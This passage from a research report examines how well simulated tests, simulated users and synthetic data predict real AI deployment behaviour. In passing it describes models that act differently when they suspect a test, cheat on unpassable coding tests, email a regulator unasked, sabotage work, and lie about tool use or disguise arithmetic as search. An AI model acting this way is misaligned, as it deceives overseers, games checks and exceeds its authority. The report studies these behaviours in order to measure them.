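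The same researchers tried to improve a scenario in which a model learns that it is about to be shut down. They gave the simulator real system prompts (the standing instructions that a deployed model receives), tool definitions and code, but the judge still almost never took the simulated records for real ones. Rewriting the scenario to be more believable raised the share that passed as real to 15.0%. Adding the real materials to the rewritten scenario raised it only to 19.3%, so the task was the main reason the judge could identify the simulations.

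### Whether realism changes the result

If models behave well when they suspect a test, a more realistic test should reveal more misbehaviour. So far the evidence is mixed.

Kissane and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 coding problems with a test that no honest solution could pass, and told it not to alter the tests. Simulated records passed as real in 4.6% of comparisons, which rose to 32.8% when the simulation used genuine system prompts, tools and code. The model's cheating rate didn't change significantly. With an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheating rose slightly, but the margins of error were wide. The researchers point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether its situation is real or simulated, and records that pass as real a third of the time may not make it that certain.

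Ahlqvist and colleagues used extra computing power to make Petri's tests more realistic. Before each step, the simulator drafts several possible actions. A copy of the tested model criticises the drafts, the simulator revises them, and the copy picks the one that looks most like real use. Another copy of the tested model then judges the finished record.

| Tested model | Simulated record picked as real, standard test | Same, refined test | Measured misbehaviour |
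|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

The refinement changed what the tests contained as well as how real they looked. Much of GPT-5.5's misbehaviour in the standard tests was drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. The model did this when it found written evidence of wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and had no one to turn to. The refined tests never created that combination. They tended to place a harmful request inside routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 went along with such requests more often than with blunt ones. On GPT-5.5, a score for how closely the tests kept to their intended scenarios fell from 0.88 to 0.73. The change in misbehaviour therefore can't be attributed to realism alone. The gains in realism may also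 be overstated, because the judge was a copy of the model that had picked the drafts.

In a second approach, Ahlqvist and colleagues ran the tested model inside software that coding agents really use, such as Claude Code, and simulated only the responses it received. They then held the task fixed, as the institute had, using the first messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions. The judges, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, picked the simulated version as real less than 20% of the time with either technique alone, and combining the techniques didn't help. The institute's best judge had been right only 62% of the time on ordinary tasks. The two results aren't strictly comparable because the sessions and simulators differed, but newer judges may be better at telling simulated sessions from real ones.

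Ahlqvist and colleagues also report a result from Gram, a framework that is similar to Petri and tests agents running on Google's Gemini models. More realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to near zero. The reduction in nudges could explain much of that drop, even if evaluation awareness did not change. In that case, the earlier tests would have exaggerated how often the agents sabotage work without being nudged.

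A model may also suspect that its surroundings are simulated without thinking that anyone is testing its conduct. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) looked for this suspicion in the written reasoning of eight models during simulated cybersecurity exercises. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other six models. GPT-6 Astra is much newer than the GPT-5.4 judge in OpenAI's tool experiment, so that judge's near-chance accuracy is weak evidence that current models would be fooled.

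If an agent suspects it is being tested, the hospital's estimates could be too low or too high. The agent may be more careful than usual if it thinks someone is checking its work, or less careful if it thinks the patients are invented and a wrong dose would hurt nobody.

### Checking whether the synthetic data helps

A tester can check whether simulated records are good enough for a particular job, rather than whether they look real. In *TraceSynth*, Sehgal, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a generator of kernel traces, which are detailed logs of what the core of an operating system does. Engineers use these logs to train programs that diagnose faults, but collecting them slows the system and can expose private information. The researchers trained one program on real traces and another on an equal mix of real and synthetic traces, then had each predict the next event in real traces it hadn't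 seen.

The main score for the predictions was macro-F1. F1 combines the share of events of a given type that the program catches with how often it is right when it predicts that type. Macro-F1 averages this over all event types, so rare types count as much as common ones. Weighted F1 weights each type by how often it occurs. The table shows the results for five kinds of computing work, using the generator that handled the longest sequences.

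| Workload | Macro-F1, real traces only | Macro-F1, half synthetic | Weighted F1, half synthetic | Right answer among top ten guesses, half synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scimark2 | 89.8% | 87.2% | 96.9% | 99.8% |
| pybench | 88.6% | 78.3% | 96.1% | 99.8% |
| ffmpeg | 81.5% | 64.4% | 93.8% | 99.7% |
| iozone | 69.3% | 40.8% | 92.8% | 99.6% |
| stream | 69.7% | 44.9% | 89.8% | 99.8% |

The synthetic traces lowered macro-F1 by only 2.6 points for scimark2, a set of regular numerical calculations, but by almost 25 points for stream. The last column doesn't show this difference, because the right answer was among the top ten guesses 99.8% of the time for both. Someone who needed a rough forecast of common events could use either set of synthetic traces. Someone looking for rare faults could perhaps use those for scimark2 but should avoid those for stream.

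Sehgal and colleagues also tested whether enforcing the system's rules would help. They extracted rules from real traces, such as which events can follow which and how long the gaps between them are, and replaced any synthetic values that broke them. This raised macro-F1 in 11 of the 18 comparisons they report, by at most 1.7 points. A synthetic trace can follow every rule of this kind and still have the wrong mix of rare events.

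These experiments used plenty of real traces for the final check. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where real data is scarce. Suppose the hospital wants a program that flags suspicious orders, but has only a small set of real orders and a large set from its generator. It trains one version on the real orders and another on both sets, then tries both versions on new real orders, one at a time. Each order gets a score x between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 means the versions did equally well, and a higher score means the version trained with synthetic data did better.

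The test treats the evidence as the winnings of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the synthetic data helps:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + μ × (x − 0.5))

Here μ is the size of the bet, which can depend on earlier results but not on the current one. If the synthetic data doesn't help on average, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The hospital can check after every order and stop as soon as wealth reaches 20, without raising its risk of a false positive above 5%. With μ = 1 and a score of 0.6 on every order, wealth reaches 20 after 32 orders. With a score of 0.51, it takes about 300. Real scores would vary, so the test would usually take longer. The 5% limit assumes that the new orders are independent draws from the conditions in which the hospital will use the program.

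Tao and colleagues developed a faster version of the test for cases where a few large differences slow it down. It assumes that synthetic data can't make the program worse on average, and that when the data doesn't help, gains and losses are symmetric around zero. In experiments on classification, wireless scheduling and radio maps, it identified useful synthetic data with far fewer real samples than the basic test, and kept false positives below the chosen level. But a hospital with an unchecked generator has little reason to assume that synthetic data can't do harm. Sehgal and colleagues describe their synthetic traces as doubling the training data. If both training sets contained the same real traces, adding synthetic ones worsened predictions on every workload in the table.

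Passing either version of the test wouldn't show that the generator resembles the hospital. A training set in which half of the orders are wrong could teach a program to spot errors very well but be useless for estimating how often errors happen. The hospital could adapt the basic test to its own question by betting on forecasts instead of trained programs. For example, it could use the generator to predict each day how many planted errors its pharmacists will catch, then compare those predictions with a simple forecast based on last week's average.

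Checking rare events still takes many real orders with this method. If the two versions of the flagging program differ only on harmful errors, and one order in 1,000 contains such an error, the other 999 score 0.5 and leave the gambler's wealth unchanged. A gambler with μ = 1 would need eight harmful errors, or about 8,000 real orders, to reach 20 units, even if the version with synthetic data got the highest possible score on every harmful error. Planting wrong orders would speed this up, but the result would apply only to the kinds of error that the staff thought to plant.

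## How well do simulated users stand in for real ones?

Language models that play users are now the most common plausible generator, and researchers have compared them with people more directly than any other kind of generator. The hospital could use them to play the doctors who dictate orders and complain about mistakes, but most comparisons so far involve customers of shops and airlines.

### How a simulated user works

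Many of these tests use the format of *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer service agents. A language model plays a customer, following written instructions. In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The agent under test never sees these instructions, so it has to ask what the customer wants. It also has to look up the order with its tools and follow the shop's rules. A program then checks whether the shop's database ends up in the correct state.

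*T1-Bench* (2026), a similar benchmark, describes each turn with a formula:

next message = user model (behaviour instructions, goal, conversation so far)

A tester can change the behaviour instructions without changing the goal. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) does this by adding a persona, such as a user who leaves the order number out of the opening message or answers only one question at a time. The scenarios can come from real life. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) builds them from complaints that customers posted on the social network X.

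Some designers deliberately make simulated users easy to serve. The users in *T1-Bench* try to finish the task efficiently and never ask for anything the agent's tools can't do. This simplifies the benchmark, but real customers do ask for things the agent can't do, and escalation rules are often meant for those conversations.

### Two comparisons with people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested simulated customers on the retail tasks from *τ-bench*. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and on 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. An agent's measured success rate therefore depends partly on which model plays the customer.

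They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty by how many of five simulated runs succeeded, and took three tasks from each level. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the US participants and 50% of the time with simulated users. These averages are close, but they hide larger errors in both directions. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it managed only 39.0% with people. The researchers measure such gaps with a calibration error:

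calibration error = w₁ × |h₁ − s₁| + w₂ × |h₂ − s₂| + …

Here h and s are the success rates with human and simulated users at one level of difficulty, and w is the share of human conversations at that level. For the US participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points.

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably luck. A task the agent completes 20% of the time has about a one in three chance of failing five runs in a row, so new simulated runs on the "0%" tasks would probably have produced some successes. Luck doesn't readily explain the gap at the 60% level, because the agent's average over all retail tasks was higher, at 67.8%.

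The fit also varied between groups of people. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The agent's success rate did not differ by a statistically significant amount between countries, but it did between the two US dialect groups. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over. In that age group, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The researchers recruited white speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, so they can't separate the effect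 of dialect from other differences between the groups.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, covered more tasks and more simulators. They had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 retail and airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the main agent. Their User-Sim Index averages six scores out of 100. Four compare behaviour: style, how customers give out information, how they clarify things and how they react to errors. The other two compare the agent's success rate and the ratings that customers give it. For each behaviour, the score is

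100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (simulated rate + human rate)

For example, people used polite words in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o used them in 49.0%, which gives a score of about 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an overall index of 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

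In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name and postcode. The human customer typed only those. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message. The simulated conversation took three turns, compared with eight for the human one. Overall, 29.0% of the human messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People were also more likely to blame the agent when something went wrong, whereas simulated customers often politely suggested another approach.

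Cooperative users like these make the agent's job easier. It doesn't have to draw out missing facts or keep track of them over many turns, and it gets another chance after a mistake. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated users are also uniform, so a thousand rollouts may repeat much the same easy conversation.

A low success rate isn't evidence of realism either. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate people than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models were bad at following the task instructions.

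The causes of failure can differ even when the success rates are similar. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. A hospital that relied on simulated doctors might therefore work on the agent's errors and overlook the misunderstandings that doctors cause.

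Both studies used participants who were role-playing. None of them owned a broken air purifier, so real customers might complain more or give up sooner.

### Believable answers, unrealistic populations

A set of simulated people can be unrealistic even when each of them looks believable. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested this in *Plausible but Not Valid*, using a 68-question survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about organisational change, engagement and performance at work. They gave 37 language models the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, job and education, and had each model answer the questions as each person.

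The models usually got the direction of the main relationships right, such as managers scoring higher than other staff. But traits that are fairly separate in people tended to merge in the simulated employees, perhaps because a model that treated a persona as hardworking gave it good answers on everything. The simulated employees' answers also varied too little. The standard deviation of one person's answers averaged 0.79 points for the simulated employees and 1.19 for the real ones, and the models chose the ends of the scale less often.

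The best model scored 0.81 out of 1 for overall similarity to the full survey, and the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that reproduces the spread of answers and the correlations between them without a language model, scored 0.82, though it had the advantage of using real answers from the other 163 employees. A hospital would need such data to use a copula, but if it had the data, it might gain little by using a language model instead.

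Averaging the 37 models' answers for each person lowered the score to 0.56, below that of any individual model, because it removed much of the variation between people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and reports that combining simulators with different habits brought the simulated population closer to real users. These findings are compatible because a mixed population can keep the differences that averaging removes.

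These problems are hard to see in a single record. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) warns that judges who rate simulated conversations one at a time can miss patterns that appear only across a whole population. Many discriminator tests share this limitation.

### What happens to a rule triggered by complaints

Suppose the hospital pauses its agent for the rest of the day once doctors have made five complaints. On an ordinary day the agent makes 12 errors that a doctor can see, and on a bad day, perhaps after a faulty software update, it makes 24. Simulated doctors complain about 10% of these errors and real doctors complain about 25%. These numbers are invented. If complaints are independent of one another, the binomial distribution gives the chance of a pause.

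| | Simulated doctors | Real doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.4% | 16% |
| Bad day | 9% | 75% |

The simulated complaint rate is too low by a factor of 2.5, but the rate of pauses on ordinary days is too low by a factor of 36, because a pause needs several complaints on the same day. In the simulation, the rule seems to cause almost no disruption and do very little good, so the hospital might drop it as unnecessary, or keep it without arranging for anyone to take over when the agent stops. In reality, the rule would stop the agent on three out of four bad days and about one in six ordinary days.

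Matching the average complaint rate might not be enough. Suppose two teams of doctors work on alternate days, and one complains about 45% of visible errors and the other about 5%. The average is still 25%, but the rule pauses the agent on 35% of ordinary days. A generator in which every doctor complains at the average rate would put that figure at 16%. The spread matters because the doctors who complain most work on the same days. If each error reached a doctor picked at random from both teams, the figure would return to 16%.

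Rules based on satisfaction ratings have a similar weakness. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 rated conversations that people had also rated, and it overestimated those people's willingness to use the agent again by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale. A rule that paused the agent when ratings fell below a set level would trigger too rarely if the simulated user overrated the agent in this way.

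Simulated users can also push back more often than real ones. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) had several newer models write the user's next message in real chat logs. When the assistant had challenged something the user believed, 20.5% of the real users who replied pushed back, while a GPT-based simulator pushed back in 27.1% of its replies. Most of the other simulators also pushed back more often than people did, but Claude Haiku 4.5 pushed back less often.

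The GPT-based simulator also pushed back for different reasons than people did. When the assistant's challenge was wrong, the simulator disputed it 49% of the time and people 24% of the time. When the challenge was right, the rates were much closer, at 21% and 19%. A language model decided which challenges were wrong, but when Huang had a different model label some of the challenges, the rates for wrong ones were similar, at 50% and 27%.

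If the hospital sent every disputed order to a pharmacist, a simulator like this one could make the rule seem to catch about twice as many errors as it really would. Doctors may be better than ordinary chat users at spotting the agent's mistakes, since they know what they dictated. The hospital therefore has to check whether its own simulated doctors complain too little or too much, and what makes them complain.

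### Better instructions and better personas

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more like a person on 50 tasks by telling it to give out information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

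Seshadri and colleagues had mixed results too. Asking the simulated user to be less polite improved calibration for Indian and Kenyan participants but worsened it for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user a local name and city improved the fit for India but worsened it for Kenya.

*AutoSim* (2026) reports a similar limit in simulating people who use a conversational search tool. The default simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Changing the prompt altered such statistics, but a classifier could still easily tell simulated sessions from real ones. Closing the gap required changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

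*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* instead generates personas with a program that an automated search repeatedly rewrites. The search favours versions whose simulated users look human and cover the range of real behaviour. Averaged over 19 features of their messages, these users overlapped with 79% of the human distribution, compared with 56% for the standard simulator.

The researchers also trained one agent partly on conversations with these personas and another only on conversations with the standard simulator. In 239 chats with 36 people, the agent trained with personas succeeded 36.4% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the other agent. Chance could explain that difference in so few chats, although comparisons within the same tasks showed a stronger effect. The agent trained with personas also took unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats, compared with 18.6% for the other. But the search requires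 real conversations from the same setting, and the hospital has none with its agent yet.

### What simulated users are still good for

Zhou and colleagues still consider simulated users valuable for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons of models. A simulated customer can start afresh with every agent, while a person who has returned the air purifier before would bring that experience to the next attempt. The hospital could rerun its whole set of conversations overnight whenever the vendor replaced the model.

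*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank used simulated customers to screen configurations of a customer service agent. The researchers tried 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, then tested the chosen model on real customers. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points. The researchers argue that a simulation used for screening doesn't have to reproduce live figures exactly, as long as it reveals differences large enough to affect the decision. The live test showed that the chosen model was better than the one in use, but not that it was the best of the 29.

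For other uses, whether simulated users are good enough depends on which result someone needs. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) simulated each of 40 people who had shopped with Amazon's assistant Rufus. The simulated shoppers closely matched the real ones on whether to buy something, with an F1 score of 0.9, but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė likewise accept synthetic respondents for a pilot study that needs only the direction of an effect, but advise against using them to calculate how many people a study needs or to replace those people.

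There is less evidence that simulated users rank agents correctly. Seshadri et al. and Zhou et al. each had people talk to only one agent, so neither study shows whether several agents would rank in the same order with simulated users as with real ones. Cooperative users could change the order, because users who volunteer everything probably help an agent that is bad at asking questions more than they help other agents.

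Comparing deployment policies has the same difficulty, because bias in the simulated users doesn't cancel out if it affects only one of the policies. The hospital could use the same simulated doctors to test its complaint rule and a rule under which a pharmacist reads a random tenth of the orders. If those doctors complain too rarely, the complaint rule won't stop the agent often enough, but the random check will be unaffected.

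Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for the broad comparison and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, to see whether the ranking and the main conclusions hold. At the hospital, a few doctors could dictate orders to a test version of the agent that is set up to make mistakes. Counting their complaints would replace the simulator's 10% with a measured rate, although doctors may be more likely to let a mistake pass when they know no patient will receive the drug.

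## How well have simulated deployments predicted real ones?

Simulated users are only one part of a generator. To test a whole simulation, a developer can use it to forecast how often a system will misbehave after release, then release the system and count how often it does. Few such results have been published, and the most detailed come from Williams and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers who also built the tool simulator.

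The forecasts are about how a model behaves and don't compare deployment policies. The simulation also starts from real conversations with an earlier model, and the hospital has no such conversations. The results therefore indicate what a generator can achieve with much better grounding than the hospital's.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has four steps:

1. The researchers pick a random message that a user sent to the current model. They keep the conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
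2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. A grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, checks the reply for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
4. After the release, the same grader checks real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

They usually measure the error of a forecast as a factor:

error = larger rate / smaller rate

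A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies is wrong by a factor of 2 whether the real rate is 5 or 20.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Eleven of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour are disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. The researchers settled their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but made those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 afterwards.

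The simulation covers only one reply, so it can't show how a user would react to it. In early experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

The same grader scores the model's behavior both before and after release, so an accurate forecast predicts only what the grader will count. If the grader misses half of the model's lies both times, the predicted and observed rates can match exactly while both are half the true rate.

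### Predicting the direction of change

Before a release, a developer may mainly want to know which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common. OpenAI already had a test that could help, called Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the 20 kinds, all of them disallowed content. Three changes of model give 27 comparisons for these nine kinds, and in 13 of them the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so for seven (54%). Among large changes in all 20 kinds, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

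The simulation was wrong about only one of the 13, disallowed sexual content. It predicted that the rate would fall between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies.

The gap between the simulation's 92% and the 54% for the older test, Challenging Prompts, is partly due to extremist content, which accounts for three of the older test's six misses. No model had failed any of the test's extremism prompts, so it predicted no change each time, while the simulation picked up the changes. In the ten cases where Challenging Prompts did predict a change, it got the direction right seven times and the simulation nine times. For changes smaller than 1.5, neither method did much better than guessing, with the simulation right in eight of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in nine. For GPT-5.4 alone, counting changes of every size, each method got seven of nine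 directions right.

To predict whether a rate would rise or fall, the researchers compared the simulated rates for the old and new models. An error that affects both models equally cancels out in this comparison. For hateful content, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. The simulation underestimated both rates but correctly predicted the increase.

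### Beating last release's rate

A developer can also forecast without a simulation, by assuming that every rate will stay where it was. Williams and colleagues predicted that their simulation would do better than this for GPT-5.4, but overall it didn't. The table gives six of the 20 rates, each per 100,000 replies. The simulation was closer than the old rate in the first three rows and further off in the last three.

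| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic in the browser and presents it as a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Compared with GPT-5.2's real rate, the forecast implied that the behaviour would almost disappear, but it tripled.

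The simulation was closer than the old rate for 11 of the 20 kinds. For the overall comparison, the researchers used a standard statistical score, the negative log-likelihood. For a forecast p and a real rate r, it is

score = −[r × ln p + (1 − r) × ln(1 − p)]

where a lower score is better. The simulation's average score was slightly worse than that of the old rates, and the test for an improvement gave p = 0.66.

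This score gives the most weight to common misbehaviour. The simulation's 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts adds about 40 times as much to the score as its 3.5-fold error on extremist content, although extremist content may do more harm. The total also depends heavily on two kinds of dishonesty. The simulation did worse than the old rates overall, but it would have beaten them if fabricated facts had been excluded, and lost by more if lying about tools had been excluded.

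The simulation came closer to the new rate than the old rate did for eight of the 11 kinds that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the announcement of the study, compares the simulation with the old rates only on the kinds that changed a lot, because it says these matter most for assessing risk. That is a fair point, but nobody knows before a release which kinds will change a lot. Choosing them afterwards also guarantees that the old rate is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for every kind compared.

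Across all 60 forecasts for three models, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are more than 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that roughly separates the common kinds from the rare ones will correlate well. For the 20 published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old rates, and the median error is about 1.5 for both.

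A developer who has both kinds of information could combine them:

new rate ≈ old real rate × (new simulated rate / old simulated rate)

For harassment, this gives 56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6, or about 54, which is much closer to the real 63.4 than the simulation's 36.5. Across the nine kinds of disallowed content with published figures for both models, the average error (a geometric mean) would have been about 1.4, compared with 1.5 for the simulation alone and 1.6 for the old rates. Nine rates from one release are too few to establish that the combination is better, particularly when the calculation is done after the real rates are known.

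### What the researchers knew, and when

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods. One made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was. The other, a copying error, gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rate look like a poor forecast.

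The table gives the p-values at each stage. A low value is evidence that the simulation did better than the rival method.

| Forecasts | Against the old rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The researchers made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the final 0.047 as confirmation. The April changes may have improved the simulation, but anyone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts, which didn't clearly beat either alternative.

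The researchers also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear at a rate of about three in 100,000 or more. Their audit of about 700,000 real items from GPT-5.4's deployment found none. On average, a behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in a sample of that size, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The conclusion therefore depends on the researchers' assumption that the audit would detect any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. Their only evidence for this assumption is the case of calculator hacking in GPT-5.1.

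Simulated deployments mostly miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated setting differs from the real ChatGPT, or because people start different conversations with the new model. To separate these causes, the researchers ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations from its own deployment. They could then split each error in two:

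forecast / real rate = (forecast / same-model rate) × (same-model rate / real rate)

Here the same-model rate is the rate in the extra simulation. Apart from chance, the first factor comes from the difference in conversations and the second from the setting. The two errors can also offset each other. If the setting halves a rate and the old conversations double it, the forecast will still match the real rate.

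The simulated setting caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setting, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. Eight of the 11 forecasts for disallowed content were too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety estimate.

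Another possible cause is that simulations without simulated tools contain fewer surprises than real use. When Williams and colleagues posted the study on an online forum, a commenter asked which situations lead a model to remark that it may be in a test. The reply listed tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last looked at it, and suggested that these explain why such remarks are less common in those simulations. Fewer surprises may also lead to less misbehaviour, since, according to the study, unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned actions.

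Differences between old and new conversations mattered less, but the evidence comes from successive versions of similar models. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work for a model much more capable than its predecessor, because people might bring it tasks that aren't in the old logs. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within a single deployment than from one deployment to the next, although changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT during deployment may explain some of that. The researchers now think it may be better to use only the most recent conversations.

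### Using older, public conversations

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to older ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish the chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with real rates. The rest of the method stayed the same, so this tests how well it works with conversations that are less like current use.

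Predictions based on WildChat, a public dataset, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given way, they were right 63.9% of the time. That is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but anyone choosing a model this way would still be wrong more than a third of the time.

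*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the forecasts from public WildChat data were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. This is a wide range, but the rates span four orders of magnitude, so the forecasts could still separate common failures from rare ones. The public data also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though the models in the original chats had never done it.

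The forecasts were much worse for six kinds of agentic misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. WildChat contains few such conversations. About two-thirds of the sample had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these six kinds as for the rest. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight kinds of misalignment, which include these six, so the two figures were probably calculated differently. The agentic forecasts were also significantly worse on a likelihood-based score.

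A model's private reasoning can reveal whether a false statement was deliberate, but outsiders usually can't read it either. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error on misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0. The error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, the two methods ranked 53 of 55 pairs in the same order. This is surprising, because Petri uses invented, high-stakes scenarios and WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats. Perhaps models that behave well in ordinary chats also behave well when the stakes are high. Or perhaps Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults, such as making things up, in which case the agreement is little evidence about rare, serious failures. Sheahan and Carroll don't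 know which explanation is right. Neither ranking measures behaviour in real deployment, so both could be wrong even where they agree. The judge was an OpenAI model, and they acknowledge that it may have favoured other OpenAI models.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI now publishes forecasts of this kind in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described them as experimental, with "sometimes significant biases". The forecasts also covered the model without ChatGPT's other safeguards, which can stop a bad reply, so OpenAI expected bad replies to be less frequent in real use.

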